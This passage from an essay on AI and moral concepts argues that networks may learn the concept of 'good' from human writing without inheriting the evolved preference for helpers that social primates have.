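A firmer result wouldn't necessarily support the idea that people and networks share concepts either. One of Kulveit's readers suggests that intelligent social primates arrive at the concept of "good" because they live and cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, and that intelligent insects with a different kind of society might not. If babies inherit a preference for helpers from such ancestors, that would help explain why people in different cultures share moral concepts. A network has no such ancestors. It could still learn the concept from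 what people write, but that wouldn't give it the preference.
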